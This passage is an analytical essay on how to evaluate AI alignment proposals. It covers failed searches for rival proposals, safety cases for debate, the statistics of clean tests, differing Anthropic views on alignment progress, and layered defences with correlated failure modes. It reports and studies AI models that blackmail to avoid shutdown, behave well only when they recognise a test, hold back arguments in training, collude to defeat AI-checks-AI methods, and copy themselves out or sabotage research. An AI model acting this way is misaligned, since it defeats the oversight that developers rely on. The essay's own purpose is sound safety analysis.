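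Mathematicians recently learned that an algorithm they had sought for decades existed but was hard to find. The algorithm is for linear programming, which means finding the best value of a simple formula when the variables must satisfy a set of inequalities, as when a factory plans its output with limited materials. Efficient algorithms already existed, but the number of arithmetic steps they took depended on how many digits the numbers had. Researchers wanted a strongly polynomial algorithm, meaning an efficient one without this dependence. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released one that AI had found, as Sophie Huiberts (November 2026) reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. Huiberts calls finding such an algorithm one of the two big open problems in optimization.

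The better algorithm existed but was very hard to find. A month before it was found, someone could have argued that the existing algorithms were probably the best possible, since so many able people had failed to improve on them in this respect.

The other problem Huiberts names turned out the opposite way. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. AI disproved it, and the disproof, which Gil Kalai (November 2026) discusses in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False...*, passed the proof checker Lean. Researchers had failed to prove the conjecture because it was false. The two failures would have been difficult to tell apart beforehand.

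The strength of the evidence from a failed search also depends on the searchers' tools. If AI agents can find what human researchers missed for decades, then humans' failure to find a better alignment proposal is weaker evidence that none exists than it seemed a few years ago.

### Why a failed search can count against a proposal

The fourth of the five assumptions, that a theory is more likely to be right if it has fewer alternatives, is probably the least secure. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, says that it begs the question. Dawid and colleagues defend it on the grounds that scientists have no perfect method for choosing the true theory when false ones also fit the data. Van Basshuysen replies that scientists don't pick theories at random, and that nobody has shown why a theory should be less probable with a million alternatives than with a hundred.

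That seems too strict. If scientists can make mistakes, they usually have more ways to make them when more false theories fit the data.

Van Basshuysen also offers a counterexample with ten hypotheses, each with a probability of 0.10. The first five imply a background hypothesis, and the other five imply that it is false. Scientists then learn that the first hypothesis is false. Ordinary updating raises each of the other nine to 0.11 and lowers the background hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.44. Van Basshuysen treats this drop as additional evidence and updates again, which lowers each of the four remaining hypotheses that imply the background hypothesis to just under 0.10.

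This appears to count the same evidence twice, but a small change fixes the example. If the discovery that rules out the first hypothesis is also half as likely when one of those four is true as when one of the last five is, the probability of each of the four falls from 0.10 to 0.07, even though fewer alternatives remain. The effect depends on why an alternative was ruled out, as well as on how many are left.

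For proposals, the fourth assumption can fail altogether. When many false theories fit the data, the one scientists have is more likely to be false. But when there are many adequate ways to make a system safe, the problem is probably fairly easy, and the proposal researchers have is more likely to be adequate. When there are few, the problem is probably hard, and any particular attempt will probably fail.

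This invented example is not from Dawid and colleagues, who discuss theories. In it, "few" and "many" alternatives are equally likely, and a search fails with probability 0.8 if there are few and 0.4 if there are many. After a failed search, the probability that there are few is (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4), or two thirds.

| | Chance of success if few | Chance of success if many | Before the search | After a failed search |
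|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Proposal | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

Both rows have the same search and result, but the result supports the theory and counts against the proposal. This is because, if more alternatives make success more likely, the first bracket in the proof's sum becomes negative while the second stays positive, which reverses the inequality.

If researchers do find an alternative, the theory's probability drops to 0.20 and the proposal's rises to 0.40. So a supporter of debate should be pleased if another group finds a different method that meets the standard, because this suggests the standard isn't so hard to meet.

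Further failed searches could never take the theory above 0.5 or the proposal below 0.1, even if each were independent of the others given the number of alternatives, because they are evidence only about how many alternatives there are. In reality they would count for less, since the same difficult problem can make every search fail.

The reversal depends on what the searchers are looking for. In the example, they were looking for other adequate proposals. Often they can look only for proposals that pass the available tests, which inadequate ones may pass too. If almost no others pass, the tests may be strict, which is good news for the proposal that did. The problem may also be hard, which is bad news. Whether the failed search counts in the proposal's favor then depends on how well the tests detect inadequate proposals.

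### From the best available to the best possible

A failed search may still be useful as part of a longer process. In *Explanatory Consolidation*, Dellsén argues that scientists move gradually from judging a theory "best" to judging it "good enough", and he illustrates this with Fresnel's wave theory of light.

Between 1815 and 1818, Fresnel argued that light is a wave, while the leading theory, Newton's, held that it consists of particles. Fresnel's theory explained how light bends around the edges of objects, and it made the surprising prediction that a bright spot would appear in the middle of a disc's shadow. François Arago confirmed that the spot exists, and Newton's theory couldn't explain it.

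The British physicist David Brewster agreed that Fresnel's wave theory was the better one, but would use it "only as a temporary auxiliary". He complained that no available theory could explain certain results, such as nitric acid gas absorbing some wavelengths of light and not others. Leading physicists adopted the wave theory in the late 1820s and early 1830s, and by the early 1840s almost all of them accepted its main claims.

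On a popular view, an explanation is good enough when its overall quality, including its simplicity and scope, exceeds a fixed threshold. Dellsén thinks Brewster's caution is hard to reconcile with this view. Physicists had accepted Newton's theory, so they must have thought it met the threshold. Fresnel's theory was better, so it should have met the threshold too, yet Brewster and others hesitated to accept it.

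Dellsén has two other objections to the threshold. The first is that scientists can see that a Sun-centred model is simpler than an Earth-centred one, but cannot measure how simple either is in absolute terms. The second is that there is no good place to put the threshold. If it is so high that only the best possible explanation can pass, there is no point in comparing explanations. If it is lower, an explanation may pass even though there is a better one that no one has thought of yet.

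Dellsén proposes asking why a theory is the best one available, instead of using a threshold. The optimistic explanation is that no better theory is possible, and the pessimistic one is that a better theory is possible but nobody has formulated it. One of these must be true, so comparing them doesn't create a new bad-lot problem.

Explanatory consolidation is the process by which the optimistic explanation gradually becomes the better of the two. Part of the evidence comes from experiments and observations. After the 1919 eclipse expeditions found that the Sun's gravity bends light, any rival to general relativity had to explain that as well as everything else the theory explained, so it became less plausible that a better rival existed. The rest of the evidence comes from repeated failures to think of something better. Either kind of evidence may be enough by itself. Dellsén suggests that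 Perrin's experiments may have established the existence of atoms without the need for a long search for alternatives.

This is a convincing account of how scientists come to trust a theory, but it doesn't carry over well to proposals. The process gives scientists reason to think their theory is the best possible explanation, but the best possible proposal may still be inadequate. Dellsén recognises a smaller version of this problem, since even the best possible explanation might be false, and tentatively suggests living with the risk. But the developer of a system that could cause a catastrophe needs to know the risk that even the best proposal is inadequate.

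A fixed threshold, however, suits proposals better than explanations. Researchers can state what probability of harm they will tolerate, even if they have trouble measuring it. If a proposal really meets that standard, it doesn't matter that someone may later think of a better one.

Dellsén suggests that when a better theory suddenly appears, as Fresnel's did, scientists start to wonder what else they have missed, so its arrival can be a reason not to accept it yet. The same concern applies to alignment, where four of the seven representative proposals appeared after mid-2022. At that rate, it would be premature to treat the current leader as the best anyone will find.

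### Looking for the easy rivals first

Davey's rule, that the winner must be the best of all the easily available explanations, requires an early version of this search. It prevents what Davey calls easy bad lots, which result from carelessness, as in the messy kitchen case.

Even careful people can face a hard bad lot, in which they know all the easily available explanations but the truth isn't among them, or they have no good reason to think it is. Davey imagines investigating a rumour that Bigfoot lives in a large forest about which even experts know very little. A quick search finds nothing, and neither do later searches at night and in summer or hidden cameras. "There is no Bigfoot here" is now the best available explanation. But the investigator keeps finding surprises in the forest, so they can't expect this explanation to remain the best as they explore further, and they aren't yet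 justified in believing it.

Davey therefore adds a second condition, that the reasoner must be justified in believing the explanation would stay the best if inquiry continued freely. If a dictator banned research, for example, the leading theory would keep its place, but this would be no reason to believe it. The same goes for an alignment method that keeps its lead because nobody funds work on its rivals.

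Research on systems much more capable than people resembles the forest. Researchers can satisfy the first condition by reading widely and asking people who work on other agendas. They cannot yet satisfy the second, because new proposals appear often and nobody knows much about such systems.

Davey also admits that the second condition may make the comparison unnecessary, because evidence strong enough to show that a theory will stay ahead of every future rival may be enough to support the theory directly. This is a reason to spend more effort testing the leading alignment proposal itself than establishing its lead.

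### What a serious search would need

Failing to find a serious rival to a proposal is informative only if the search would probably have found one that existed. Few claims that a proposal has no serious rivals come with evidence that the search met this standard.

People searching for alternatives should first write down what counts as one, including the required safety standard, the acceptable overhead and the kinds of system it must cover. They should then relax some of these constraints and search again. Oriti observes that dropping an assumption about what a good explanation must look like is often enough to produce new candidates. If removing the requirement that a method use no more than 5% extra compute yields three more proposals, that limit was partly responsible for the shortage of alternatives.

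Oriti recommends a principle of proliferation: construct as many alternatives to the leading theory as possible, and work on them until they could replace it. A list of one-paragraph ideas isn't enough. When comparing an established programme with a new one, Oriti also asks how much each has achieved for the time, people and money it has received. A proposal that ten people have worked on for a year may look worse than one that 300 people have worked on for five years, and still be the better approach.

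Oriti pairs proliferation with a principle of tenacity, under which scientists may stick with a theory they find promising while others develop its competitors. This seems better than asking a proposal's supporters to look for its replacement, since they have little reason to look hard.

People searching for better agendas should have different intellectual backgrounds as well as different employers. If they all learned the field from the same papers, ten failed searches may be only slightly stronger evidence than one failed search that no better agenda exists. AI agents can add many more attempts, but they also tend to produce variations on published methods unless someone makes them reject familiar ideas.

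It would also help if researchers recorded which proposals they reject and why. A proposal that failed a well-designed test can probably stay rejected in that form. One they dropped because of an untested assumption or inadequate tools deserves another look when the evidence or tools improve.

Finally, researchers can measure how often a search misses an existing solution. They could give teams problems with known solutions that the teams haven't seen, and count how often the teams find one. The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues provides a rough figure. For three of seven alignment failures, none of the human researchers' ideas met even a low standard, although AI agents found methods that did.

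If human searches miss an existing method three times in seven, and always find nothing when none exists, a search that finds nothing should lower the chance that a method exists from 50% to 30%. Seven cases are too few for a precise estimate, and those researchers had at most a day, so a longer search would presumably miss less often. But public benchmarks already measured the failures in that study, and the miss rate could be much higher for problems without benchmarks.

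## Testing one proposal against a fixed standard

Someone who has stopped looking for rivals to a proposal can still examine the proposal itself. Iranzo thinks this kind of examination is what justifies a theory, and that the bad-lot objection wrongly assumes a theory is justified by being better than its competitors. On this view, comparison is neither necessary nor sufficient for justification.

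Comparison with rivals isn't necessary, because scientists often have only one explanation for a set of facts. They can still be justified in believing it if it connects facts that seemed unrelated, leads to successful predictions and requires few changes to what they already accept. If justification grew with the number of comparisons, anyone could make a theory more credible by inventing bad rivals for it to beat.

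Iranzo agrees with van Fraassen that winning the comparison isn't sufficient, but they disagree about whether we are ever justified in believing the best explanation. Iranzo argues that the mere possibility of a better, unknown explanation doesn't undermine belief in a good one, and that a critic needs some reason to think a better one is likely. This seems reasonable for beliefs but too lenient for safety decisions. A developer who has to keep the risk of catastrophe below 1% can't dismiss an unknown flaw as unlikely if its probability is 5%.

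Most of Iranzo's standards for a good explanation, such as simplicity, are little help in judging whether a method will keep a system safe, but the variety of the facts explained is useful. Someone who sees a man in a black suit and white collar may infer that he is a Catholic priest. Seeing him in the same clothes every morning adds nothing, but learning that he knows Latin strengthens the inference a lot. Similarly, researchers usually learn more about a proposal from a new kind of test than from another hundred tests of a kind it has already passed.

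### Safety cases and defeaters

Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and defence often judge a single system against a standard by writing a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) reports that several AI companies have committed to producing safety cases, or something similar, for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds.

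A developer's argument that a system is safe will probably have to change as systems improve. A developer can now try to argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe. For a more capable system, the developer might argue that monitoring and restrictions would prevent one. If those aren't enough, the developer needs an alignment safety case, which is an argument that the system won't choose to cause serious harm even though it could. Only an alignment safety case shows that an alignment proposal is adequate.

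John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, developed eliminative argumentation, a method for deciding how much confidence such an argument deserves. Engineers using it state a claim, list the defeaters (specific reasons for doubting a step in the argument), remove as many as they can with evidence, and report the ones that remain.

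Suppose the claim is that a lamp will light when somebody flips the switch. One defeater is that the bulb may be dead. An engineer can examine the bulb, but may do so carelessly, which is a reason to doubt the evidence. The reasoning may also have a gap, because a good bulb, a live circuit and a connected switch guarantee light only if nothing else can go wrong.

Ruling out a rival proposal may do nothing for the one that remains, but ruling out a way for a proposal to fail always helps. Let D be a condition that would certainly make the proposal fail. The proposal can be adequate only if D is absent, so

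P(adequate given not D) = P(adequate) / P(not D)

If a proposal has a 40% chance of being adequate and a 20% chance of having a particular defect that would make it inadequate, ruling out that defect raises its chance of being adequate to 50%.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment researchers for borrowing the idea of a safety case without enough of the practice. In established industries, engineers use the safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. Much alignment work instead treats it as a justification that developers write after building the system. The criticism applies less to Buhl and colleagues, who wrote their case for a system that doesn't exist yet to find out what research it would need.

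### A safety case for debate

Buhl and colleagues imagine a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The danger is that it sabotages the work, for example by producing false results. Developers send it questions in an offline data centre, where it runs for perhaps 12 hours and does what would take a human one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper before the developers reset the data centre.

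They train the agent by debate. In the version that Buhl and colleagues have in mind, one debater breaks an answer into smaller claims that support it, and the other estimates how probable each of these is. The safety case has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play, where neither could do noticeably better by changing its strategy.
2. When they play this well, their answers are wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
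3. The error rate stays low during deployment, because the developers keep training the agent.
4. At that error rate, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The second claim is hard to support, because the developers need debate for questions whose answers they can't check. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an ideal procedure that explores every argument and counterargument and puts each line of argument to a simulated human judge. Running this procedure would take far too much computation. A debate follows only one line of argument, but if both debaters play well, the result is evidence of what the ideal procedure would have concluded, just as one game of Go is evidence of which player is stronger. The developers have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as the ideal procedure, and that the ideal procedure's answers are mostly true.

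The table lists the main reasons for doubting the first two claims.

| Reason for doubt | Response so far |
|---|---|
| Debaters may avoid certain good arguments so that training won't reinforce them | Several ideas, but no reliable method |
| Training may get stuck before the debaters play well, or take too long | Weak evidence, and hope for better theory |
| The agent may manipulate its own training | An assumption that a slightly superhuman agent couldn't |
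| A debater may win with an argument whose flaw is too hard to find | A new form of debate meant to make this a losing strategy |
| Some truths may be impossible to defend step by step | None, and the problem may be common in AI research |
| A debater may use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument | Another form of debate prevents this, but the one in the sketch doesn't |
| Human judges may make systematic mistakes | Trial debates, which could miss unknown biases |
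| Small errors in the estimated probabilities may change the answer | No evidence yet that this is rare |

None of these doubts has been permanently resolved. Buhl and colleagues say the first has no reliable answer, which they call a major gap. One idea is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back. The response to the third doubt depends on how capable the agent is, so the doubt would return with a stronger agent.

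The fourth claim requires low stakes, in a sense that Buhl and colleagues take from Christiano. Let ρ be the largest loss that any single decision can cause, and k the number of decisions the agent makes before its next round of training. Stakes are low if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. If the training objective is perfect, an agent that makes T decisions falls short of an aligned one by at most a constant times ρk√T in total. The average shortfall per decision is therefore at most a constant times ρk/√T, a limit that halves every time T quadruples.

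If a bad decision wastes at most $100 of computing time (ρ) and the developers retrain the agent every 50 decisions (k), ρk is $5,000, which a large company can afford. If one decision could let the agent copy itself onto the internet, ρ might be as large as everything at stake, and frequent retraining would no longer be enough.

Buhl and colleagues also make the worst-case assumption that the remaining errors are coordinated steps in a plan to cause harm. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions before each reset and gets 1% of them wrong would take about ten such steps. The fourth claim holds only if ten steps can't cause a disaster.

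Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument for safety this way, though they hope better techniques will change that. Their sketch is still more useful to a developer than knowing where debate ranks among other agendas, because it identifies what researchers would have to prove before anyone relied on debate.

### Looking for a story in which it fails

Paul Christiano described a similar method in a 2021 essay on research methodology. He alternates between proposing an alignment algorithm and looking for a plausible story in which it produces a badly misaligned system. If he finds such a story, he changes the algorithm or abandons it. The story has to be concrete, but it doesn't have to be likely.

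The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, used this method in a 2021 report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and sensors. One researcher proposes training the AI to answer questions about the diamond, using cases where people know the answers. Another points out that the AI might instead learn to report what a person watching the cameras would believe. It would then answer correctly throughout training but wrongly once a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of a camera.

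This kind of criticism takes few resources, doesn't require a dangerous system to experiment on, and gives researchers a specific problem to fix. But the story about the vault shows only that the AI could learn the wrong lesson, not that it probably would, so researchers who reject every proposal with a plausible failure story may reject some that would work. That may be acceptable when a failure would be catastrophic. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and accept a flawed proposal because they missed its failure story.

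### Why a count of defeaters is not a probability

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein report confidence as a pair of numbers, so an argument with nine of its ten defeaters removed scores 9|10. They stress that this is not a fraction. An engineer may have removed nine far-fetched defeaters and left one with a 30% chance of being true. If that defeater would be fatal, the chance of failure is at least 30%. Splitting one of the nine into five smaller ones would change the score to 13|14 without making anything safer.

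The list may also be incomplete. If every failure mode on or off the list would make the proposal inadequate, then

P(adequate) = P(no listed failure mode applies) × P(no unlisted one applies, given that no listed one does)

Suppose each of a proposal's 20 listed failure modes has a 1% chance of still applying, and there is a 10% chance that an unlisted one applies, with all these chances independent. The chance that the proposal is adequate is then 0.99²⁰ × 0.9, or about 74%. Removing all 20 listed failure modes would raise this to 90%, the most that work on the current list can achieve. The bad-lot problem therefore arises here too, because the list can omit failure modes just as a comparison can omit proposals.

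Safety cases often assume that their list of possible failures is complete. Buhl and colleagues name three things that could stop the ideal procedure from finding the truth, and add a separate claim that there are no others. The evidence for that claim would be that enough people had tried to find more. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers from the company's own models, likewise includes the claim "Threat modeling is sufficient". Stating the assumption openly lets a reviewer ask for evidence of it.

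Some of that evidence could come from a technique that ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose two teams search separately for failure modes. The first finds 20 and the second finds 15, with 12 in common. The second team found 60% of the first team's list, so it probably found about 60% of all failure modes, which suggests a total of 25. Together the teams have found 23, leaving about two undiscovered. If they had only five in common, the estimated total would be 60, and the teams would have missed half of them.

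The estimate is too low if both teams tend to miss the same failures. This is likely in alignment, because subtle deception would be hard for anyone to find. A large overlap between their findings is therefore only mildly reassuring, though a small one is still a clear warning.

### What clean tests prove

Tests can catch failures that nobody has listed, because a tester may notice a system doing something wrong without having predicted it. Clean results also put a limit on how often the system fails. If it fails at a rate p, the chance of 300 independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

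p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If the failure rate were above about 1%, all 300 trials would therefore have been clean less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1%. The probability that the rate is at most 1% also depends on how likely a low rate was before the tests, so it may not be 95%.

As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure put an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million clean trials. With 300 trials, the limit is 1% if none fail and about 1.6% if one fails. Even a 1% failure rate may be far too high, since a system that does 10,000 tasks a day could fail 100 times a day.

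The limit also applies only to conditions like those in the tests. Suppose 2% of a system's real tasks are of a kind the testers never tried. The 1% limit holds for the other 98%, but the system might fail at all the untested ones. The overall limit is then about 3%, and more tests of the old kind could never bring it below 2%. If the untested tasks include the few where the system could do lasting damage, the overall rate isn't very informative.

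A system that can recognise tests makes this problem worse. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is misaligned but behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and that an aligned system would always pass. If a misaligned system would recognise every test, 300 clean results leave the chance at 10%. If it would fail to recognise one test in 1,000 and misbehave in that test, the same results lower the chance to 7.6%. If it would miss one in 100, they lower it to 0.5%. The value of the results therefore depends heavily on how realistic the tests are.

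Developers can also watch how a system reasons and acts outside tests, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### What good behaviour today is evidence of

Researchers at the same company can look at the same models and draw different lessons. Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* gives a hopeful account of Anthropic's results. The company's best measure at the time was automated auditing, in which one AI puts a model in a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and another judges how the model behaves. By this measure, Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the company's May models, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still.

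Earlier models were often willing to blackmail people to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic reduced the rate in its tests to practically zero, from Sonnet 4.5 onwards, simply by adding some training examples and prompts aimed at such behaviour. It also removed a dataset that made Opus 4.5 more likely to suspect it was being tested. The final model was less suspicious and better behaved. If its good behaviour had mainly been an act for testers, less suspicion should have made the results worse, although other changes in training may have contributed.

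Leike admits that this is alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models do. Anthropic worked for much of 2025 on difficult tasks where success is hard to judge, but made little progress. Still, Leike argues that people only need to build a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. They should be able to check its work, since alignment research is their own field.

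Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, agrees in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current models are fairly well aligned, but worries that the reasons for expecting alignment to be hard haven't yet been tested. Hubinger explains this with a scale of difficulty from Chris Olah, another Anthropic researcher. The scale runs from trivial, through building the steam engine and the Apollo programme, to settling P versus NP, a famously hard question in theoretical computer science.

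If developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect, alignment is no harder than building the steam engine, and Hubinger expects them to succeed. But the evidence so far doesn't rule out that alignment is as hard as the Apollo program. The next table uses invented probabilities to show why.

| Difficulty | Probability beforehand | Chance that today's models behave well | Probability afterwards |
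|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine or easier | 40% | 90% | 47% |
| Apollo | 40% | 70% | 37% |
| P versus NP or harder | 20% | 60% | 16% |

Good behaviour makes the easy case only slightly more likely, because it would be fairly common in the harder cases too. Someone who thinks hard alignment problems would already have shown up in today's models should put lower figures in the third column, and would then become much more optimistic.

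Hubinger's own estimates moved in a similar way. In early 2024, Hubinger thought there was a 5–10% chance that training a model to predict text would make it catastrophically misaligned. By November 2025 this was down to 1–5%. But Hubinger had given 10–15% to the danger that reinforcement learning would bring out a misaligned character the model had learned to imitate, and 20–25% to the danger that training systems to pursue goals over long periods, as in running a company, would reward them for seeking power. Such a system might then behave well in training to protect its own goals.

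Hubinger doesn't combine the 2024 figures, but if the three dangers were independent, the midpoints would give about a 37% chance of at least one catastrophic problem. Lowering only the first danger's probability to 3% would reduce this to 34%, so a real success against one danger can leave most of the original risk in place.

Developers have encountered the second danger, but those cases were easy to detect because the models often wrote down their bad intentions. A more capable model could hide them better. As of November 2025, Hubinger thought developers had hardly begun the kind of long-term training that would test the third danger.

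Hubinger also thinks that having AI do the research is a very good plan, so the disagreement with Leike is narrower than the titles suggest. They disagree mainly about whether the hard problems will arrive before AI can do most of the work of solving them. Hubinger expects that people will still have to do much of that work when the problems arrive, and that making the AI researcher trustworthy may itself require solving some of them. There may also not be enough time, which Leike accepts as a risk. The 2026 studies of AI researchers provide some support for both sides, since agents did very well on failures they could measure but models were poor at judging which research plans were better.

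If people can't reliably evaluate a finished system, Hubinger expects the best evidence to come from first testing the training method on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned. According to Transformer, researchers can measure whether a method succeeds or fails on these models. A method that repeatedly corrects them has passed a test against a fixed standard. However, the misalignment researchers create may not resemble misalignment that might arise without their help.

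### An outside review

Anthropic's August 2026 report is an example of a developer's argument. Its eight main claims about misalignment include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Anthropic supports the second claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to cause misalignment, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour.

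In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from that summer's models "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic has since raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the newer report.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the argument on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.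 Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. The company had the right to veto or redact the review, but they say that it removed nothing and that they didn't change their conclusions.

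Their verdict gives some reassurance about the models of July 2026, but very little about the alignment methods behind them. A model that couldn't cause a catastrophe would get the same rating whether its alignment training had worked or not. The argument that models are too weak to cause a catastrophe may not hold for long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Once a developer can no longer rely on that argument, it will need much stronger evidence that its safeguards or its alignment training work.

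## Checking whether combined proposals would fail together

Many researchers accept that no single alignment proposal is adequate, but argue that none has to be, because developers can use several at once. If one fails, another may still keep the system safe. Engineers call this defence in depth. Nuclear plants, for example, must run reliably, but they also have surveillance systems and emergency plans in case something goes wrong. People often compare such safeguards to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where an accident happens only if the holes in every slice line up.

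The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes all current techniques as flawed, but adds that layering them "can offer much stronger protection". The science journalism site Foom reports that Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published documents that mention defence in depth as a plan for their most advanced systems.

Combining proposals is a serious answer to the bad-lot objection. A combination is itself a proposal, and it may be adequate even if none of its parts is, so adding it to the list can raise coverage. For example, three layers that each fail 10% of the time could together meet a 1% standard, but only if all three fail at the same time no more than 1% of the time.

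### What layering assumes

Dung and Mai imagine ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1, any one of which would be enough to ensure safety. If the failures are independent, all ten fail with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, which is far safer than relying on a single technique that fails with probability 0.01. But if the ten always fail in the same cases, the probability of disaster is still 0.1, the same as with only one of them.

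Even a moderate correlation removes much of the benefit. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two layers that fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, where ρ is the correlation between their failures:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two layers each fail 10% of the time, both fail together 1% of the time when the correlation between their failures is 0, 3.7% when it is 0.3, and 10% when it is 1.

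The arithmetic also holds only if one working layer is enough. Suppose a developer needs both debate to produce honest answers and a separate tool to confirm that the debaters aren't holding back. If either fails, so does the argument for safety. If each has an independent 10% chance of failing, needing the second component raises the argument's chance of failing from 10% to 19%.

Finally, the methods have to be compatible. Dung and Mai think that learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalization and representation engineering fit easily into current practice, in which developers teach a model most of its abilities first and align it afterwards. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a system learns its abilities and its alignment together. Scientist AI needs a new kind of training, and nobody knows how well it would combine with the rest.

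### Seven proposals and seven failure modes

To find out which proposals might fail together, Dung and Mai chose seven conditions that could affect very different methods:

- **Cost:** developers can't or won't pay the "safety tax", which is often a loss of performance.
- **Capability:** systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models start pretending to be aligned early in their development.
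- **Collusion:** AI systems work together to undermine methods that use one AI to check another.
- **Emergent misalignment:** narrow training, such as teaching a model to write insecure code, makes it misbehave in many other areas.
- **Evaluation:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Generalization:** what a system learns in alignment training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

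They then judged by argument, without running experiments, whether each condition would give each proposal a real chance of failing. They call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". In the table, "yes" means that they judged the proposal vulnerable to the condition.

| Proposal | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
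| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

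Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization have almost identical rows. They differ only in that human feedback doesn't use one AI to train another, so AIs have no opportunity to collude. All three correct a model after it has acquired its abilities, and all three need a person or an AI to judge its work. They are also the cheapest methods, so a developer who combines only the convenient ones may get little extra protection. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three alone carries a high risk.

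Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these failures but have much larger drawbacks. Dung and Mai expect a Scientist AI to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification needs people to break down every task. A company that fears falling behind its competitors probably won't adopt either. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might, and they consider Scientist AI the more practical of the two.

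The table doesn't always match the text around it, and the differences appear in both the October 2025 preprint and the version published in 2026. The table marks iterated amplification as free of deception and collusion, but according to the text, AIs working on different subtasks may be prone to both. The table marks capability as unclear for Scientist AI, but the text lists it as a failure mode, because a very capable system might develop its own goals or do great harm without them.

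The table and the detailed analysis both list dangerous generalization as a failure mode of representation engineering, since the method might train a model to deceive more skilfully. According to the closing discussion, however, the method isn't prone to dangerous generalization. The discussion also gives it a moderate safety tax, though the analysis calls it low-cost.

These seemingly small slips affect the conclusions. Dung and Mai call Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising because they have the fewest failure modes. If the detailed text is right, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two, and Scientist AI has two instead of one, which is no better than representation engineering.

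### Why debate and representation engineering

Dung and Mai favour combining debate with representation engineering. According to the table, the two share only the generalization failure, whereas human feedback and AI feedback share five failures. Debate might expose a deceptive model that could fool representation engineering. Representation engineering doesn't need AIs to check one another or people to judge difficult work, so it might still function where debate fails.

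Representation engineering and Scientist AI have no failure mode in common, so overlap isn't the only reason for the choice. Debate is attractive partly because developers could probably afford it. But nobody has yet built it into a leading general-purpose model, and Dung and Mai say it is an open question whether it works in practice.

The pair is also less safe than it looks in the table, which considers one condition at a time. Deception and collusion could occur together and defeat both methods. Suppose each has a 20% chance of occurring, deception always defeats representation engineering, and collusion always defeats debate. Both methods then fail 4% of the time if the two conditions are independent, but 20% of the time if deceptive systems always collude. The second case may be closer to the truth, since a system hiding its aims has a reason to help others hide theirs.

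Dung and Mai's judgment that deception would not make debate fail is also doubtful. They base it on formal results in which honest strategies succeed. But Buhl and colleagues, in their safety case for debate, had no reliable way to stop debaters from avoiding good arguments during training, and a deceptive model might do that.

Two methods that share a failure mode could still fail in different cases, because a failure mode doesn't make failure certain. Dung and Mai's table shows where to look for correlated failures but doesn't measure how correlated they are.

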